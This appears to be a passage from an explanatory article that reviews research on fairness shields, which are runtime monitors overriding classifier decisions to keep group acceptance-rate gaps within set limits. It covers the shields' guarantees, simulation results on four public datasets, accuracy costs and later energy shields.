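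This condition gets easier to meet over time, unlike the one for Static-BW. Suppose κ = 0.1 and the first period of 50 people ended with no gap. The smaller group then needs at least 12 members on record, because the next 50 people might all come from the other group. Once each group has 20 members, 1/n(a) + 1/n(b) is at most 0.1 and can only fall. If the gap is within κ at any check from then on, the shield can guarantee that it will be within κ at every later check, whoever arrives. At the rates in the Adult dataset, the smaller gender group reaches 20 members after about 62 people on average. In Bank Marketing, the smaller age group takes about 770 people, or more than 15 periods of 50.

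The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, it fails if the shield has rejected both people from group a and all 98 from group b, yet the gap would stay at zero forever if the shield kept rejecting everyone.

### Shields that give up

Static-BW and Dynamic shields stop intervening when their conditions fail. For Static-BW, the recursion assigns no penalty to a period in which either group has too few members. For example, with T = 50 and a minimum of ten per group, if only four of the first 45 people belong to the smaller group, that group can no longer reach ten, so the shield accepts every remaining recommendation unchanged. It resumes intervening after the check, but does not correct for any unfairness in the earlier period.

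The formal definition of Dynamic removes the fairness requirement for a whole period if the condition fails at the start. Cano Córdoba describes a less abrupt rule for the experiments, in which both shields enforce fairness until the run can no longer recover from failing the condition, then stop until the next period begins. When a Dynamic shield resumes, it still has the earlier decisions on record, so it can correct for them.

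This design is worrying in a fairness tool because the conditions fail when one group is scarce, so the shield is switched off more often when the minority is smaller. A Static-Fair shield keeps intervening whatever the mix of groups. Simulation is needed to estimate how often the three shields succeed when their conditions don't hold.

### Computing once or every period

Static-Fair and Static-BW shields need only one computation, before deployment, after which each decision is a table lookup. Cano and colleagues suggest them for fast applications such as choosing online ads. But these shields cannot account for earlier periods, so they intervene often and restrictively in the long run.

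A Dynamic shield needs a new table at every check. The table doesn't grow with the record, because the earlier counts are fixed and the program only has to compute what the next T people could add to them. For demographic parity with T = 50, each table has 316,251 tallies. Cano and colleagues recommend Dynamic shields for settings such as banking, where there is time to recompute. A pause between quarters would hardly matter to a bank, but an ad server might have to choose hundreds of ads during that pause.

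### The open question of an optimal shield

The finite-horizon shield has been proved to have the lowest cost for a single deadline, but nobody has proved this of any shield for repeated deadlines. Cano and colleagues define an optimal periodic shield as one that passes every check on every run and, among all such shields, has the lowest worst-case cost. Worst-case cost means the expected cost of the next period after whichever history makes that cost highest. They leave open whether any shield attains this minimum, and they call their own three shields "best-effort" approaches.

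Some shields pass every check, such as one that rejects everybody. Finding the lowest-cost one is hard because there are infinitely many, and each must handle a record of any length. Cano Córdoba conjectures that an optimal shield exists but has no finite description. A Dynamic shield avoids the problem by computing one period at a time, but its guarantee is conditional. For future work, the thesis suggests a shield that gives up some of the cost savings to keep the guarantee on every run.

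Even then, the guarantee would differ from long-run fairness in the usual sense, where the gap shrinks toward zero as decisions accumulate. With κ = 0.2, a lender could keep one group 15 percentage points behind the other at every check forever without breaking the periodic limit. Cano Córdoba lists preventing such runs as another open problem. Cano and colleagues later introduced energy shields, which are intended to combine short-term and long-term guarantees.

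## What the simulations found

Cano and colleagues tested their four shields by running stored records of real people through classifiers, with and without a shield. The finite-horizon shield stayed within its limit on every run, as they had proved it would. The simulations are more informative about the loss of accuracy, which no theorem covers. This loss was usually small for demographic parity, but for equal opportunity it was so large that the shields seem to have rejected nearly everyone.

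### How the experiments worked

The people came from four public datasets. Adult (about 45,000 people) is used to predict income, and COMPAS (6,172) to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Cano and colleagues list German Credit (1,000) and Bank Marketing (41,188) as credit tasks. They compared groups by gender and race in Adult and COMPAS, by gender and age in German Credit, and by age in Bank Marketing, for a total of seven pairings of dataset and protected attribute.

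For each pairing, the researchers trained the same neural network in five ways. The ordinary method, empirical risk minimization, is designed only to reduce prediction errors. The other four also discourage unfairness during training. DiffDP penalizes a difference in acceptance rates between groups, while HSIC and Prejudice Remover penalize two kinds of statistical dependence on the protected attribute. LAFTR trains the network to hide the attribute from a second network that is trained to predict it.

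The single-deadline tests had a horizon of 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. The bias threshold κ was 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, and each combination of pairing, training method and threshold had 30 runs. The repeated-deadline tests used only the ordinary classifier and had 20 runs, each with ten periods of 50 decisions.

The preprint gives every override the same cost. Cano Córdoba's thesis describes the cost as the classifier's confidence in its recommendation but reports the same results, so at least one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

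Computing a shield on a desktop workstation took about 1 second and 30 megabytes of memory for demographic parity, and 1.5 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes for equal opportunity.

### Fairness at a single deadline

Without a shield, 44% of runs broke the limit for demographic parity and 65% broke it for equal opportunity. (A table in the preprint's appendix gives 42.5% for demographic parity.) With the finite-horizon shield, no run broke either limit.

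The unshielded figures reflect both the classifiers' bias and a large element of chance, because the runs are so short. A run of 75 people from the Adult dataset includes about three qualified members of the smaller gender group. If there are exactly three, their acceptance rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so even an unbiased classifier would often exceed a limit of 10 percentage points on the gap between the groups.

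Most shielded runs ended well within the limit, with a median gap of 42% of the limit for demographic parity and 21% for equal opportunity. In at least a quarter of the shielded equal-opportunity runs, the gap was zero or nearly zero, as it would be if the shield gave everyone the same decision.

### The accuracy cost of demographic parity

Utility loss is the drop in classification accuracy that the overrides cause. Cano Córdoba measures it relative to the accuracy without a shield, so a fall from 80% to 76% is a loss of 5%.

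At κ = 0.1, the average loss for demographic parity was at most 3.5% on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but 6.5% to 8.7% on Bank Marketing. At κ = 0.2, it was about 1% or less on the first three and 2.8% to 3.9% on Bank Marketing. A few averages were slightly negative because the overrides happened to correct more mistakes than they caused. Cano and colleagues don't tabulate losses for κ = 0.05, the strictest limit, where they would be highest.

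On the Bank Marketing dataset, the shield reduced accuracy more than rejecting everyone would have. In that dataset, 88.7% of the people have the label "reject", so a program that rejected everyone would be 88.7% accurate and have no gap. Compared with the ordinary classifier, which was 91.3% accurate, rejecting everyone would have reduced accuracy by 2.8% in relative terms, while the shield reduced it by 8.7%.

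The crude input distribution θ is a likely cause. It set the probability of an "accept" recommendation at 50%, but a classifier with that accuracy can't have recommended accepting more than about 20% of the people. A shield with a realistic θ might have done much better, though it would still minimize overrides rather than errors.

The shield reduced accuracy slightly less when the classifier had been trained for fairness. Averaged over the seven pairings at κ = 0.1, the loss was 2.7% for the ordinary classifier and 1.8% to 2.4% for the four trained for fairness. But fairness training itself also lowers accuracy. On Adult with gender as the protected attribute, DiffDP lowered it from 85.2% to 82.5% before any shield was applied. After subtracting the reported shield losses, accuracy is about 83.6% for the ordinary classifier and 82.1% for the DiffDP classifier. For someone who only needs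 to meet a 10-point limit after 100 decisions, using the shield alone kept more accuracy in this case. DiffDP did reduce the classifier's underlying gap from 16.5 points to 0.2, which a shield can't do.

### Equal opportunity by rejecting nearly everyone

The losses for equal opportunity were much larger on three of the four datasets. At κ = 0.1, they were about 2% to 3% on Bank Marketing, 8% to 12% on Adult, 16% to 20% on COMPAS and 52% to 60% on German Credit.

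Cano and colleagues don't explain why the datasets differ so much, but their tables suggest an answer. The share of people with each label is the accuracy a program would have if it gave everyone the same decision. Subtracting that from the ordinary classifier's accuracy gives the accuracy lost by accepting or rejecting everyone. This comparison is inferred from the published figures and does not appear in the papers.

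| Dataset and attribute | Reported loss with shield | Loss from rejecting everyone | Loss from accepting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 11.7% | 11.7% | 70.9% |
| Adult, race | 11.6% | 11.9% | 70.8% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 3.0% | 2.8% | 87.7% |
| COMPAS, gender | 18.4% | 16.6% | 30.3% |
| COMPAS, race | 18.9% | 15.9% | 29.8% |
| German Credit, age | 58.7% | 59.8% | 6.3% |
| German Credit, gender | 54.4% | 60.3% | 7.3% |

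The reported losses roughly match the loss from rejecting everyone, across a twentyfold range. The published loss table labels only four of its seven rows. The other three are assigned here by alphabetical order, but the four labeled rows show the same pattern on their own. The match isn't exact, partly because the label shares describe whole datasets, while the runs use samples. Acceptance counts would show whether everyone was in fact rejected, but the papers don't report them.

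Uniform decisions are expected, since equal opportunity forces a shield to treat everyone alike until one group has enough qualified members on record. But nothing in the theory requires the shield to reject everyone. With a θ that treats both recommendations as equally likely, accepting everyone should rate no worse than rejecting everyone. On German Credit, where 70% of the people have the label "accept", accepting everyone would have reduced accuracy by only 6% to 7%. Something in the implementation may have favored rejection.

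Loosening the limit to κ = 0.2 lets a shield make its first exception after four qualified members of a group instead of nine. This reduced the loss on German Credit to between 25% and 38%, which is still large. The AAAI version of the paper says that shielded classifiers are in most cases "slightly" less accurate. That reasonably describes the demographic-parity results outside Bank Marketing, but not these results.

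### Results for repeated deadlines

The simulations with repeated deadlines show how the shields perform when the conditions in their theorems fail. The percentages cover all datasets and all four values of κ.

| Fairness measure | Shield | Runs where the condition held | Runs that were fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% |
| Demographic parity | Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% |
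| Demographic parity | Dynamic | 100% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Static-Fair | 0% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Static-BW | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Equal opportunity | Dynamic | 49.8% | 100% |

Static-Fair did well although its condition never held. For demographic parity, this fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the combined gap grows large only if the mix of groups varies widely between periods. For equal opportunity, the perfect score may be less impressive because Static-Fair's losses at κ = 0.1, including about 62% on German Credit, were again close to those of rejecting everyone. Acceptance rates that stay near zero can't differ by much.

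Static-BW did worst. Its theorem guarantees success when the condition holds, so about 70% of the demographic parity runs where the condition failed must have been fair anyway. It also had the highest losses for demographic parity at κ = 0.1, at 6% to 12%, compared with 2% to 9% for Static-Fair and 0.5% to 2.1% for Dynamic. Its losses for equal opportunity were lower than Static-Fair's on most datasets, but Cano and colleagues attribute this to the shield switching off so often.

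The Dynamic shield was fair on every run, and its losses for equal opportunity were only 2% to 14%. Most of its loss came in the early periods, which makes sense because each new decision changes the overall rates less as the record grows.

However, the 100% for Dynamic's condition can't refer to the condition in the theorem. At κ = 0.1, the theorem requires at least six members of the smaller group among the first 50 people, even when the first check finds the largest gap the limit allows. In Bank Marketing, 50 people include only one or two on average. The experiments must have used a looser test, perhaps whether the program could still find a suitable shield. The perfect fairness score is therefore evidence that Dynamic works well in practice even in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

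### Energy shields

Three of the five authors, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, presented a different kind of shield, the energy shield, at the FAccT conference in June 2026. It overrides decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the record becomes more unfair. *Energy Shields for Fairness* sets two targets for the record: staying within a wide range after an initial period and approaching a narrower one in the long run.

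Cano and colleagues illustrate the method with an advertising platform that shows ads for two companies, A and B. The shield has a pivot, a share of ads for A at which it never intervenes. If A's share so far is above the pivot, the shield keeps every ad for B and replaces an ad for A with some probability. With a pivot of 0.5, one of their formulas for this probability is 4(x − 0.5)², where x is A's share. Under this formula, the shield replaces 4% of A's ads when A's share is 60%, and 16% when it is 70%. Under a steeper formula, 1 − exp(−128(x − 0.5)²), it replaces 72% when A's share is 60%.

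A shield for a biased decision maker has to keep overriding decisions even when the record is balanced. Suppose the platform picks A's ads 65% of the time and the desired share is 50%. When the share is at 50%, the shield must replace A's ads with probability (0.65 − 0.5)/0.65, or about 23%. A's chance of being shown is then 0.65 × 0.77, or 50%, so the expected share stays at 50%. Cano and colleagues prove that the share converges to 50% with probability 1, and that in the long run the shield overrides 15% of all decisions, which is the difference between 65% and 50%.

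The same design works for demographic parity. The shield monitors the difference between the groups' acceptance rates and may override a decision only if that decision would move the difference away from the pivot.

The short-term guarantee is weaker than the finite-horizon shield's because it holds with high probability, not on every run. The general formula for it is also very loose. For a tolerated range of 40% to 60% and a long-run share of 50%, the formula puts the chance of being outside the range after t decisions at no more than 2·exp(−t/3,200). After 500 decisions this bound is about 1.7, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, and it doesn't fall below 5% until nearly 12,000 decisions. The program that designs the shield therefore calculates the early probabilities exactly and uses the formula only for much later decisions.

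The convergence proof also assumes that the decision maker's behavior doesn't change. If the acceptance probability is unknown, the shield can estimate it from past decisions and still converge. If the probability keeps changing, a steep enough shield can still keep the long-run record within a range, but it can't guarantee convergence to one value.

### Energy shields against the older shields

Cano and colleagues compared an energy shield with the Static-Fair and Dynamic shields for demographic parity over 500 decisions, divided into ten periods of 50. The 18 settings used Adult, COMPAS and German Credit with three training methods. They left out Bank Marketing, which has the smallest minority of the four datasets.

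| Shield | Mean gap after a third of the run | Mean gap at the end | Mean number of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield had the smallest final gap in 15 of the 18 settings. It had the largest in the other three, all on German Credit with gender as the protected attribute, where it made at most about one override per run. In one of them its final gap was 0.095, above the long-run target of 0.075.

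Cano and colleagues set the older shields only to keep the gap within 0.15, but gave the energy shield the additional target of 0.075. Dynamic stayed within 0.15 on average in every setting and used about a quarter as many overrides as the others, so it did very well by the standard set for it. Giving Dynamic a limit of 0.075 too would have made the comparison closer. Cano and colleagues ran a similar test in the simpler advertising setting. There, the older shields left the gap near the edge of the wide range when set to that range, and intervened more than the energy shield when set to the narrow one.

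The sample also seems small. The average numbers of overrides are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests five runs per setting. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, so we can't tell whether the energy shield's extra overrides caused many more mistakes.

### What stored data leave out

People in a dataset can't react to a decision. In real lending, a group that is often rejected might stop applying, and loans can change borrowers' later credit records. Cano and colleagues assume a constant θ in the original paper and leave such feedback to future work. The energy-shield paper includes a test in which the acceptance probability rises and falls in a regular wave, but the wave doesn't depend on what the shield does.

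All the experiments compare two groups. For demographic parity, extending a shield to three groups would require six counts instead of four. With 100 decisions, this increases the number of tallies from 4.6 million to about 1.7 billion, so a computation that now takes a second could take several minutes and need far more memory. Cano and colleagues list extending energy shields to more than two groups as future work.

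Accuracy is also a crude measure of the harm that overrides do. It counts rejecting a good borrower and approving a bad loan as equal mistakes, although a bank and its customers would weigh them differently. It is also measured against the dataset's labels, which may themselves be biased, so Cano Córdoba puts "correct" and "incorrect" in quotation marks.

None of these papers reports a fairness shield in use at a bank, employer or court. The original paper's supplementary material included the code for its experiments, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no public repository for the code and no independent replication. The 2026 comparison comes closest to being one, but it is by three of the people who invented the shields.
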